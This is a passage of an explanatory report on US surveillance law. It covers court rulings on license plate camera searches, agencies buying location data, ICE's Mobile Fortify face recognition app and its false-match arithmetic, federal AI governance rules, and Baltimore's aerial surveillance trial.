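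Davis ruled that the plaintiffs could challenge the cameras, since the cameras were recording them, but not the police practice of looking up plates, because no officer had looked up theirs. He then considered what a lookup could have revealed. The system captured each of their two cars two or three times a day on average, compared with 101 locations a day in *Carpenter*. When it captured one of the cars more than once in a day, the sightings were on average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart. Both cars were among the 5% that the cameras caught most often, so the system would reveal less about most other drivers.

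The residents argued that police could fill these gaps with other information, such as interviews, doorbell video or ordinary surveillance. Davis answered that the more work officers have to do to reconstruct a route, the less the cameras are responsible for revealing it. He distinguished the case from a 2021 ruling against Baltimore's surveillance plane, which had recorded everyone outdoors across most of the city in daylight. He concluded that Norfolk's plate readers were not yet too intrusive.

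Sara Hill, a federal judge in Oklahoma, came to the opposite conclusion on October 1, 2026, ruling that a deputy's warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional. Freddie Alaniz, a deputy sheriff in Tulsa County, had noticed a Mazda with a California license plate and looked it up in Flock's national network. He then pulled over the driver, Melisa Kyle, for changing lanes without signaling, and compared her answers with the records. Alaniz told her that her short stay in California made him suspect drug trafficking. He searched the car and found 91 pounds of methamphetamine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Judge Rules a Deputy's Warrantless Flock Search Was Unconstitutional* (2026).

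Press accounts differ on whether Alaniz saw the lane change before he looked up the plate. Meza (2026) reports in *Oklahoma federal judge rules Tulsa County deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated* that he allegedly had not seen any offense. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that the lane change came first. Hill found that Alaniz's only reason for the lookup was the state that issued the plate.

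The lookup returned more than 50 records of the car's location across the country over a month. Hill accepted that drivers generally have little privacy on public roads and that the cameras reveal less than phones do. But she wrote that *Knotts* involved much simpler technology, and that phones, too, travel through public places. She objected that the plate network collects information about every passing vehicle and lets officers retrieve it whenever they like. She called this "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance" and excluded both the Flock records and everything Alaniz had found in the car.

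The ruling doesn't bind other judges. Flock expects an appeals court to overturn it and says it goes against most decisions on the subject. That was true in January, when Davis noted that courts had almost uniformly ruled for the police, but the decisions he surveyed all predate *Chatrie*. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) argues that recent cases point toward a warrant requirement.

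A California trial court, however, dismissed a challenge to San Jose's license plate camera system after *Chatrie*. In *SIREN v. San Jose*, an immigrant rights group and the state branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations had argued that police need a warrant to search the city's plate records. The court ruled on a demurrer, a motion claiming that a lawsuit fails as a matter of law even if its factual allegations are true, so it ended the case without evidence like Norfolk's on how often the cameras record each driver.

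In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, Nishar and Crocker (2026) say that the court ignored Supreme Court decisions on combining many sightings of one person, including *Chatrie*. They work for EFF, which represents the nonprofits and plans to appeal. They call San Jose's nearly 500 cameras "inescapable," but the city covers about 180 square miles, so it has about 2.7 cameras per square mile. Norfolk has roughly the same density, and Davis thought its network was mostly blind spots.

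### How complete a record must be

The judges mainly disagree about how much of a person's movements a record must contain before looking through it counts as a search. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a 2025 decision about ten robberies, a federal judge in the Northern District of Ohio called the question "close and difficult" but admitted the license plate evidence. Police had obtained at least 26 photographs of the suspect's car over six weeks, according to an excerpt in the legal post *N.D.Ohio*.

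| Case | Records | Period | Average per day | Search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | 12,898 phone locations | 127 days | 101 | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | A phone location about every 2 minutes | 2 hours | 720, at that rate | Yes |
| *Schmidt* | 42 to 63 plate sightings | 21 days | 2 to 3 | No |
| Kyle | More than 50 plate sightings | A month | About 2 | Yes |
| *Sturdivant* | At least 26 plate photographs | 6 weeks | Less than 1 | No |

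The number of sightings can't explain why Schmidt lost and Kyle won. At two or three a day, Norfolk's cameras would store 42 to 63 sightings of Schmidt's or Arrington's car in 21 days, about as many as Alaniz found for Kyle. Kyle's sightings were spread over several states, so the gaps between them were probably much longer. If the test is whether a record captures nearly all of someone's movements, Kyle's case is arguably weaker than theirs.

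Geography may explain part of the difference. A few dozen sightings can outline a cross-country trip, but the same number of sightings within one city would miss most errands. The judges also considered different databases. Davis looked at the cameras in one city, whose police may share records only within Virginia, while Hill looked at a national network.

Both could find support in *Chatrie*. Hill's approach fits Kagan's view that protection does not depend on how much data officers take. But Kagan also explained that *Knotts* did not apply because phones go into private buildings, while the car in *Knotts* had stayed on public roads. That supports Davis, whose ruling came five months earlier.

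Neither approach gives police a clear rule. Davis acknowledged in a footnote that a camera on every successive street corner might change the result, but no police chief could tell which additional camera would do so. Hill objected to cataloging people's whereabouts over "an extended period of time," which leaves it unclear whether an officer may look up where a car was yesterday. Kagan criticized the government's proposed grace period for phone data for similar reasons, asking when the period would restart and whether two investigations would get twice as much time.

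A strict warrant rule would make some police work harder. If Hill's ruling stands, prosecutors lose the 91 pounds of methamphetamine as evidence. Tokson notes that defenders of plate readers cite studies in which the cameras reduced car thefts. Flock's network handles more than 100,000 warrantless searches a month, according to audit logs seen by 404 Media, a technology news site. Police with good evidence against a suspect could often get a warrant, but getting one for each lookup would take a good deal of time, and officers could no longer use the network just to see whether a driver looks suspicious.

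Schmidt and Arrington have appealed. The Institute for Justice, which represents them, argues that the government can't monitor people's daily movements without a warrant. The appeal will go to the Fourth Circuit, which ruled against Baltimore's surveillance plane program. In *Chatrie*, the court's judges split seven to seven on whether the police had conducted a search, so their ruling in this appeal is hard to predict.

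### Location data that agencies buy

Agencies can also buy location data. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn't Enough*, law enforcement agencies began buying it from brokers after *Carpenter* to avoid asking a judge for a warrant. Much of the data comes from phone apps and online advertising. In 2025 ICE bought tools from Penlink, a surveillance software company. One of them, Webloc, lets an analyst mark an area on a map, see which phones were there and follow where they went. This closely resembles the search in *Chatrie*, but without the judge who approved the warrant or the company that insisted on narrowing it.

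Agencies argue that the Fourth Amendment limits what the government may force people or companies to hand over, and that buying data involves no force. They see no reason why an officer shouldn't buy a phone's location history if an advertiser can. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercially available data.

The main reply is that the right to privacy belongs to the phone's owner, so the company has no right to sell the data to the police. Courts already treat hotels this way, since a clerk cannot consent to a police search of a guest's room. Kagan's opinion strengthens this reply, because she wrote that people who use ordinary phone services do not share their data in a way that lets companies freely pass it to the government. Removing names from the data doesn't settle the matter, since the records of the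 first 19 users in *Chatrie* were also anonymous, and a phone's location at night often reveals who owns it.

*Chatrie* involved a warrant that compelled Google to act, and the Court did not rule on whether agencies can buy location data without a warrant. The opinion has wording that supports either answer. In one passage, Kagan wrote that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information," which an agency buying data does not do. In her final statement of the holding, the intrusion happens when officers "access" the data, which a buyer also does.

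The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying location data without a court order. The House passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the bill expired when that Congress ended without a Senate vote. Montana passed a law on such purchases in 2025, but state law can't control federal agencies such as CBP.

Members of Congress have since introduced two bills on plate readers, Bot Mutiny reports. Republican Senator Josh Hawley sponsors one, and Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez are behind the other. One of the bills would add safeguards, and the other would cut off federal use and funding of the cameras. The safeguards bill would still let agencies buy plate histories under new conditions, so its value would depend on whether those conditions include a warrant.

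### What the rulings mean for border agencies

*Chatrie* fairly clearly applies to CBP and ICE when they compel a company to provide historical phone locations, and inland they will generally need a warrant.

CBP officers face the same uncertainty as the police over plate records. CBP's databases look more like the one in Kyle's case than the one in Norfolk, because they cover the whole country and officers may search five years of commercial records. If the plate readers behind them recorded a car as often as Norfolk's recorded Schmidt's and Arrington's, five years would produce roughly 3,700 to 5,500 sightings of it. Davis's reasoning might lead him to call a lookup in such a database a search, although there would still be gaps between sightings. CBP could also argue that it had bought the records.

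A warrant requirement would affect predictive flagging much more than ordinary lookups. An officer who already suspects a driver can take the evidence to a judge, but software scans everyone's journeys for odd patterns before there is a suspect, so there is nobody against whom officers could show probable cause. If the scan counts as a search, even a warrant might not make it constitutional. In August 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi cited *Chatrie* in ruling that warrants for cell tower "dumps," which cover every phone that connected to a tower, were unconstitutional general warrants, according to Smalley.

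Courts might instead decide that the search begins only when an agent opens a flagged driver's record. The agent would then need probable cause, and a flag for a quick overnight trip could hardly provide it if only one such flag in 200 is right, as in the earlier example. Hill made a similar point about the circumstances the government cited against Kyle, saying that ordinary Americans encounter them on long road trips.

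The exclusionary rule also helps only defendants who find out about the search. Kyle could challenge the lookup because Alaniz consulted Flock openly during the stop. When local police stop a driver on an undisclosed Border Patrol tip, the driver may never learn of a lookup. Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, the truck driver in Texas, had no trial at which to exclude evidence. People can sue instead, but the verdict in Alek Schott's lawsuit didn't decide whether tracking him required a warrant.

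### Live alerts and the border itself

None of the plate rulings prevents an officer from acting on a live hot list alert. An alert reports one location, which is close to the single public sighting that *Knotts* allows. Davis set these alerts aside in a footnote, and Virginia's law permits them for specified purposes. They are much easier to justify than a search through everyone's history because the police already have a reason to look for the car.

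But alerts can still harm innocent people. A brief in the Norfolk appeal (NYU Law, 2026) cites a Colorado case in which police held Black girls at gunpoint and handcuffed them. A plate reader alert had led officers to confuse the family's car with a stolen motorcycle from another state. The family received a $1.9 million settlement. A warrant rule for stored records would not have prevented this, but officers could have by checking the plate's state and the vehicle type against the alert.

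The law on live phone tracking is also unsettled, because both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned past locations. The decisions also leave in place the border search exception for routine searches at a crossing. If CBP tried to extend that exception to a database of earlier journeys, it would have to explain why a power to examine what someone brings into the country should also cover where that person drove last month, perhaps hundreds of miles from any border.

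## Face recognition on immigration agents' phones

Unlike a license plate, a face identifies a person directly. CBP has used face recognition at airports and other ports of entry for years. Since May 2025, CBP and ICE agents have also used it on city streets through a phone app called Mobile Fortify. In a leaked email, ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know," according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

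### From the airport to the street

DHS described how the app works in a February 2025 privacy threshold analysis, an internal form for deciding whether a system needs a fuller privacy review. 404 Media obtained the form through a public records request. An agent photographs the person, and the app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP uses to check travelers' faces. If that search finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints. The app then compares the prints with IDENT, the government's largest biometric database, which holds records on more than 270 million people according to the American Civil Liberties Union of Maine.

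A match also brings up immigration judges' decisions, including any deportation order, and information about family members, according to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide to the app by the advocacy group Just Futures Law. 404 Media reported in October 2025 that the app might later include data bought from commercial brokers, like the records discussed in the previous section.

CBP runs the matching with software from NEC, a Japanese technology company, and the app shows ICE agents the results. In its entry in the *AI Use Case Inventory*, DHS's public list of its AI systems, ICE states that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the models. So ICE detains people based on matches without having checked how often the matches are wrong. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* does rank NEC's software among the most advanced in use.

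The official case for the app, also given in the inventory entry, is that agents in the field often have little information about the person in front of them and need records from several separate systems. ICE expects faster identification to help with immigration enforcement, investigations and the protection of victims. It could also help a citizen stopped without identity papers, who might otherwise spend hours in custody while agents check records. A correct match could end the stop in a minute.

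Mobile Fortify, the app ICE uses on the street, lacks the limits that apply to face checks at airports. US citizens can decline CBP's airport checks, and if they agree, CBP keeps their photos only until it has verified who they are, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reported that ICE doesn't let anyone decline a Mobile Fortify scan, and that DHS keeps the photos and fingerprints, including citizens', for 15 years even if they match nothing.

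The app went into operation on May 20, 2025, according to ICE's inventory entry. The public learned of it five weeks later from 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. In October 2025, CBP confirmed that its agents were using the app, but DHS would neither "confirm nor deny law enforcement capabilities or methods." Three months later, DHS listed the app in the inventory.

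In a lawsuit filed on January 12, 2026, Illinois and Chicago alleged that agents had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. That would average at least 420 uses a day since May 20, 2025.

### Why a bigger gallery produces more false matches

Face recognition software turns each photo into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. A score above a set threshold counts as a match. A one-to-one check compares a face with a single photo, such as the one in a traveler's passport, to confirm that the traveler is who they claim to be. A one-to-many search compares a face with a gallery of stored photos to find out who someone is. An agent who scans an unknown person needs a one-to-many search.

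Every extra photo in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to score above the threshold. If *f* is the false match rate for one comparison and *N* is the number of photos, then:

expected false matches = *N* × *f*

chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

The table assumes that one comparison in a million gives a wrong result. Its largest gallery is the 1.2 billion face images in DHS's databases, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

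| Photos compared | Example | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The photo in the traveler's own passport | 0.000001 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 300 | The passengers on one flight | 0.0003 | About 1 in 3,300 |
| 1,000,000 | A city's residents | 1 | 63% |
| 1.2 billion | All the face images in DHS's databases | 1,200 | Almost 100% |

These figures are illustrative, because DHS may search only part of its databases and would use a much stricter threshold for a large gallery. The formula also treats comparisons as independent, though the databases hold several photos of many people. By the same formula, limiting false matches to one search in 100 among 1.2 billion photos would require a false match rate of about 1 in 120 billion. Even at that rate, 100,000 searches would produce about 1,000 false matches.

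A stricter threshold also rejects more correct matches. This is a bigger problem on the street, where an agent may take a quick photo at an angle or in bad light, than at an airport counter, where the traveler stands still and faces the camera.

The risk of a false match is greatest for people whose photos aren't in the gallery, because any match for them is wrong. When a person's photo is in the gallery, it will usually score higher than a stranger's. People who have never traveled abroad or applied for a visa are more likely to be missing from the gallery, and many of them are US citizens.

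### Wrong names, citizens and protesters

The best-documented mistake happened during a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony that agents scanned a detained woman's face and the app returned two different names, both wrong. ICE had told lawmakers that the app gives a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. That claim conflicts with ICE's own inventory entry, which describes the results as "possible matches."

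One incident can't establish an error rate. DHS could estimate one by checking face matches against the fingerprints it takes from people after an arrest, though this would miss anyone agents released after a wrong result. The number of reported errors is also a poor guide, because people in custody may never learn which name came up on an agent's phone. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI, lists the Oregon case and one other on its *Mobile Fortify* page.

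In the second case, a Border Patrol agent allegedly said that face recognition had identified a person who was observing ICE operations in Minneapolis. Three days later, the observer reportedly lost Global Entry, CBP's fast lane for travelers who have passed a background check. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but CBP runs both the face matching and Global Entry, so it could easily act at the border on something an agent recorded at a protest. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, NPR also reported in March 2026 that federal agents had approached observers by name.

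Bloomberg found that agents had pulled images from the databases while detaining American protesters and suspected undocumented immigrants. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*, the Illinois complaint describes the scan of a man who said he was an American citizen. *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026) reported that Border Patrol agents used the technology on teenagers outside a high school in Aurora, Illinois. Under the 15-year rule, DHS would keep a photo of a 15-year-old until they turned 30.

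Agents have an ordinary reason to identify some protesters, such as those who have assaulted an officer. Identifying people who are only watching or filming is harder to justify, because it shows the government who attends protests, and fear of being identified can keep others away. DHS once had a directive, issued in September 2023, in which it promised not to use face recognition to target people for exercising their constitutional rights, or for "systemic, indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring." The directive also barred agents from using a face match as the sole basis for civil enforcement.

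DHS took the directive off its website in February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. The privacy form for Mobile Fortify dates from the same month. Taking the directive off the website didn't by itself repeal it, and in November 2025 EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT*, from a group of privacy organizations, still treated it as the most recent known DHS policy. WIRED, however, reported in February 2026 that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition before it approved the app. Whether or not the directive is still in force, agents can hardly rely on a rule that their department has taken down, and the public can't easily cite it against them.

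### Privacy reviews

Federal agencies generally have to publish a privacy impact assessment before they start using a new system that collects personal information. CBP made its promise to remove hidden license plate readers in one of these assessments. The threshold analysis is only the first step toward a privacy impact assessment.

Under DHS policy, mobile apps that collect sensitive data such as biometrics and location should get a full assessment, and people should be notified when an agency collects their information, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. DHS instead treated the threshold analysis as enough to deploy the app. In that analysis, DHS acknowledged that the app collects face images, fingerprints and locations without notice or consent.

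Staff filled in the form candidly, so the review described the risks accurately, but it led to no restrictions. Nobody outside the government could object until 404 Media obtained the document months after deployment. WIRED also reported that DHS had dismantled its centralized privacy reviews before approving the app, which left fewer people who could ask for restrictions.

A second threshold analysis, made public in 2026, covers the ICE Task Force Module, an app that CBP developed for local officers who work with ICE. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that ICE might give the app to more than a thousand police forces and sheriffs with agreements under section 287(g) of federal immigration law, which lets local officers carry out some immigration duties. Anderson (2026) reported for NPR in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition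 app* that some already had it. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, Biometric Update thinks the module is probably Mobile Fortify under another name and dates its launch to September 2025. It was unclear how ICE would train the local officers or whether anyone could challenge a wrong match.

CBP launched Mobile Identify, a separate app for local officers, in November 2025. After a scan, it displays an instruction either to contact ICE or to let the person go. If it shows nothing else, it protects privacy by keeping federal records from local police, but the officer can't notice when the matched record belongs to someone of a different age or sex.

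### The White House rules for high-impact AI

In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, ordered federal agencies to manage the risks of "high-impact" AI and to stop using a system if they could not. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Law enforcement and biometric uses count as high-impact by default, but officials can decide that a particular system doesn't meet the definition.

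The minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, training for the people who use the system, a fail-safe and a way for affected people to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the system. They could waive a practice if it would seriously impede critical work, but they had to report the waiver publicly.

DHS filed its answers through the AI inventory that agencies must publish each year. This requirement began with a 2020 executive order and is now federal law. The January 2026 edition covers more than 200 active uses. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, counted 38 that involve biometrics, including 30 with face recognition.

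ICE labeled Mobile Fortify high-impact. In the app's entry, it marked all eight safeguards, from testing to user feedback, as in progress, although agents had been using the app for eight months. Under operator training, ICE wrote that "development of monitoring protocols" was under way. It gave the same answer under monitoring, so whoever completed the form may have copied it by mistake.

By labeling the app high-impact, ICE accepted that a match can be a principal basis for its decisions. This is compatible with the 2023 directive, since a principal basis needn't be the only one, but the label makes it hard to argue that the app merely assists agents.

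DHS did make that argument for other systems. It exempted 46 uses that were presumed to be high-impact under the rules and applied the label to 51, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the exempted uses is ELITE, software from the company Palantir that helps ICE find people to arrest. DHS reasoned that ELITE only produces standardized addresses. But agents can use an address to choose whose door to knock on, so the exemption depends on a narrow reading of "principal basis."

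FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that the April deadline passed without a public update from DHS. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research group, said the shutdown was no excuse because agencies had known the date for a year.

DHS posted a new inventory in July 2026. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS had generally filled in the safeguards for high-impact systems. The article doesn't discuss Mobile Fortify's entry. DHS may have finished the work on the app before April and published it late. But between the deadline and July, no public record showed that the app met the rules, and in June ICE was preparing to extend face scanning to local police.

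ICE's July inventory listed two high-impact systems as retired. One was Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had scored immigrants living in the community while their cases were pending. A higher score meant a greater risk that the person would go into hiding. The rules' deadline may have prompted ICE to retire the systems, but the agency didn't explain its decision.

Other changes reduced the information available. ICE reclassified its license plate tool, in use since September 2025, as a pilot and deleted everything under its safeguard headings. Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are small and short. CBP downgraded an app called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity without explanation and also deleted its safeguard entries. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, called the app's entry possibly "the most troubling entry in the set" because CBP had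 already done the work.

The inventory was more useful for disclosing facts about the app than for controlling its use. It confirmed the vendor, start date and unfinished tests of an app that DHS had recently refused to discuss. But each agency classifies its own systems and reports on its own safeguards, and a person whom the app misidentifies has no obvious way under OMB's rules to enforce those rules.

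### Civil rights oversight

That person could once have turned to DHS's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints from the public and advised the department on new policies. In March 2025, two months before Mobile Fortify went into operation, DHS moved to eliminate nearly all of the office's jobs, along with those of two ombudsman offices that handled complaints about immigration services and detention. A DHS spokesperson said the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would continue the work the law requires.

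The office could recommend changes but could not order agents to stop using an app, so it might not have prevented the deployment. But nobody outside DHS can count wrong matches, and the office could have used complaints from across the country to check whether the Oregon case was unusual. The cut also made the lack of an appeal process more serious. ICE was still working on one in January 2026.

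### Lawsuits and bills

Illinois and Chicago brought the broadest legal challenge. In the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), they objected to DHS's "Biometric Scanning Policy", roving patrols, warrantless arrests and use of riot control weapons. They argued that Congress had not authorized the Border Patrol's operations in Chicago and that the operations violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states.

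Judge Sara Ellis has since dismissed the case. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reported on December 1 that she ruled the state and city had sued too late and had not established standing, meaning a concrete injury that a court can remedy. They have until February 1, 2027 to file again. Because she found no standing, she could not decide whether the scans were lawful, so that question remains open.

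A person agents have scanned would probably have less trouble showing standing to sue than the Norfolk residents, who could not challenge plate lookups because no officer had looked up their plates. A Mobile Fortify scan is itself a lookup, and DHS keeps the photo. The person would have to know about the scan, but an agent holding up a phone is easier to notice than a camera hidden in a traffic barrel.

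The Fourth Amendment argument is harder. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), a case about voice recordings, the Supreme Court said that nobody can reasonably expect their face to be "a mystery to the world." The government can argue from this that photographing someone in public isn't a search. The person could answer that the search happens afterward, when agents use the photo to pull up years of travel and immigration records, and could cite *Chatrie* to argue that stored data deserves protection even when no officer had to intrude to collect it. But *Chatrie* concerned location records held by a private company, while the government already owns most of the files Mobile Fortify uses. A narrower claim about the stop itself might be stronger. Agents need reasonable suspicion to hold a person for questioning away from the border, so holding someone still for a scan without it could be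 an unlawful seizure, whether or not taking the photo is a search.

Objections in Congress have come from Democrats. In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using the app, warning that face recognition is often inaccurate, especially for people of color. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet* criticizes ICE for deploying the app while it was still a beta, or unfinished test, version.

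Representative Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced a bill in January 2026 to confine the app to ports of entry. In February, Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley proposed barring ICE and CBP from using face recognition at all. Thompson's bill fits the evidence better, because citizens can decline the airport checks and agents there can compare a face with a passport. Both bills expire if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

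DHS is connecting more of its data. WIRED reported in February 2026 that the department wanted a single system to search faces, fingerprints and iris scans across its agencies. In October, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reported that ICE was linking its enforcement systems and had already deployed 12 AI applications. If DHS merges its face galleries, each search will compare a face against more images, and the department will have to tighten the match threshold to keep false matches at their present level.

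## Aerial surveillance, from war zones and borders to US cities

An aircraft can follow people whose faces its cameras can't make out, whereas an agent with a phone needs a fairly clear picture of someone's face. In wide-area motion imagery, a plane or balloon photographs a whole town about once a second, and analysts use the pictures to trace people outdoors forward or backward in time. The US military used the technique in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the Baltimore police tried it in 2020. CBP mostly relies instead on Predator drones, which it bought to watch the border and later flew over protests in Minneapolis and Los Angeles.

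### How one camera follows a town

Each picture of Baltimore covered about 32 square miles and showed a person as roughly one pixel. A camera has a limited number of pixels, so a wider view means less detail. Covering 32 square miles, or about 83 million square meters, at one pixel per square meter takes about 83 million pixels. Pixels half a meter wide would require four times as many, about 330 million, and a person would still be a blur without a face or recognizable clothes.

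Software or an analyst turns the dots into tracks by matching each dot with one in the next picture. Someone walking at 1.5 meters per second moves 1.5 meters between pictures, so the nearest dot is usually the right one. A car at 30 miles an hour moves about 13 meters, and in heavy traffic the nearest dot may be a different car. Predicting each car's next position from its speed and direction helps, as it does with radar. But a track breaks when someone enters a building, because the pictures can't show whether a person who comes out an hour later is the same one.

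An investigation usually starts with an incident. If someone is shot at 2:10 p.m., the analyst finds the dots near the scene at that time, then runs the recording backward to see where each came from and forward to see where it went. If a dot ends up at a house, the address suggests who it might be. Street cameras and license plate readers along a dot's route can supply a face or a plate. Baltimore's analysts could often tell when a suspect or a suspect's vehicle had passed one of these devices, according to RAND's *Preliminary Report Suggests Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Pilot Was Associated with Small* (2021).

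### From war zones to Baltimore

In 2006, the US defense contractor Logos Technologies developed Constant Hawk, an early aerial surveillance system that crewed Army planes flew in Iraq. Its successor, Kestrel, hung from tethered balloons over US bases in Afghanistan. Kestrel's six cameras covered a city-sized area in every direction, and it could store up to 30 days of images. It could also monitor zones that operators had marked, so nobody had to watch them continuously.

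In March 2012, DHS tested Kestrel for seven days above Nogales, Arizona, to see how well it could track smugglers and people crossing the border illegally. Operators could use a sharper video camera alongside it to look closely at whatever Kestrel spotted.

Baltimore's police first used surveillance planes in 2016, through an Ohio company called Persistent Surveillance Systems. The public found out months later from news reports, and the police dropped the program after an outcry. The National Policing Institute (2017) concluded that the technique might help solve more crimes, but called for a more rigorous evaluation.

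The police tried again, openly, in May 2020. Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropy, provided about $3.7 million. Under the contract, the planes flew only in daylight, and analysts used the pictures only to investigate murders, attempted murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. The police said they would delete unused pictures after 45 days. The company's 15 to 25 analysts normally worked after crimes had happened, preparing a first briefing within 18 hours. Their reports could also cover people a suspect had met and where those people had come from, according to the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021).

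### What the test found

RAND, a research organization that Arnold Ventures paid to evaluate the six-month test, found that the planes provided evidence on only 10% of the crimes they were meant to help solve. The planes didn't fly at night, and the program started with one plane, added a second almost two months later and never used the planned third. Among crimes that the police had not solved within a day, the share they solved was 7 percentage points higher for crimes with aerial evidence than for similar crimes without it. RAND estimated that the program may have helped solve 11 additional crimes.

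The $3.7 million cost works out to about $335,000 for each additional crime solved. The figure leaves out any crimes that the planes deterred, and a city might consider it a fair price for catching a murderer. But RAND called the findings preliminary, and its comparison can't rule out the effect of other differences between the cases. RAND planned a citywide assessment for 2022 because criminals might have waited until dark, or work on the aerial evidence might have taken detectives away from other cases.

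The police department's own interim figures were similar. CBS News' *Baltimore Police Department Releases Preliminary Report On Aerial Surveillance Program* reported that police had closed 24% of the cases with aerial evidence and 18% of the rest. The department had received 63 complaints, 43 of them about noise. A survey of almost 850 residents found some support for the program, according to the University of Baltimore's *Schaefer Center Report Finds Signs of Local Support* (2020).

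The limits on data worked less well. New York University's Policing Project (2020), which audited the program at the police's request, found that the company kept all of its pictures indefinitely during the first three months. After that, it kept the whole day's pictures whenever the police made a request and the planes had recorded something relevant. Since the police made requests on most days, the company kept most of the pictures. In one case, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked the people who came and went. In another, they followed a vehicle over three days and listed eleven places where it had stopped. The police had told the courts that the program could not track anyone over several days, and later explained that they had meant continuous tracking. According to 1619 Education, the auditors concluded that the police had mostly kept to the contract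 and their public statements, with "a few significant deviations."

### The appeals court's ruling

Local activists sued before the planes took off. In June 2021, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas, ruled 8–7 in their favor. By then the flights had ended, a new mayor opposed the program, the city had canceled the contract, and the company had deleted all but 14.2% of the images. The majority still decided the case because the police could access the remaining images.

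Chief Judge Roger Gregory based his opinion on *Carpenter*, which protected long records of a phone's movements. Because the planes recorded everyone outdoors, the police could choose a suspect afterward and look back over 45 days. Gregory compared this to attaching an ankle monitor to every person in the city. He reached the same conclusion despite the gaps at night, since the phone records in *Carpenter* also had gaps and most people move around mainly by day.

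Gregory also rejected the argument that the dots were anonymous. He cited a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four random location points were enough to single out 95% of them. A track doesn't include a name, but the police could identify the person by combining it with a home address, street cameras and plate readers. He concluded that the police conduct a search when they access the data. The city had argued that its case was far from *Carpenter*, but Gregory pointed out that the government had collected the Baltimore data itself, whereas phone companies had collected the data in *Carpenter*.

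Judge Harvie Wilkinson objected in his dissent that the majority was ruling on a program that no longer existed, using fewer than 100 pages of evidence. He also thought the flights were lawful, because the Supreme Court had allowed police to look into a backyard from 1,000 feet without a warrant, and government planes to photograph objects half an inch wide on private property. He saw no reason to give dots on public streets more protection. He noted that tracks lasted 12 hours at most and that an analyst needed hours to reconstruct a couple of hours of movement, whereas phone records were cheap and easy to use. He compared the program to drunk-driving checkpoints, where police may stop drivers without suspicion because of the danger, and argued that Baltimore's murder rate justified letting the city's elected leaders experiment. Two of the seven dissenting judges did not join his Fourth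 Amendment argument.

Wilkinson had a point about democracy, since the city stopped the flights before the court did. But voters could stop them only because the police had announced the program, which they had not done in 2016. His argument about labor was also right for 2020, but it would be weaker if software did the tracing. The ruling leaves open what a valid warrant would look like, because a request to trace everyone near a shooting resembles the geofence warrant in *Chatrie*.

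### Predators, from the border to other agencies

CBP began using Predator drones around 2005 to counter terrorism and spot illegal crossings. The aircraft, an unarmed version of the military drone, can stay in the air for up to 20 hours and send live video of the ground from a great distance, according to the Star Tribune. An operator points its camera at one place at a time. The drone can also carry a radar called VADER, which detects moving vehicles and people over a wide area and shows the operator where to look.

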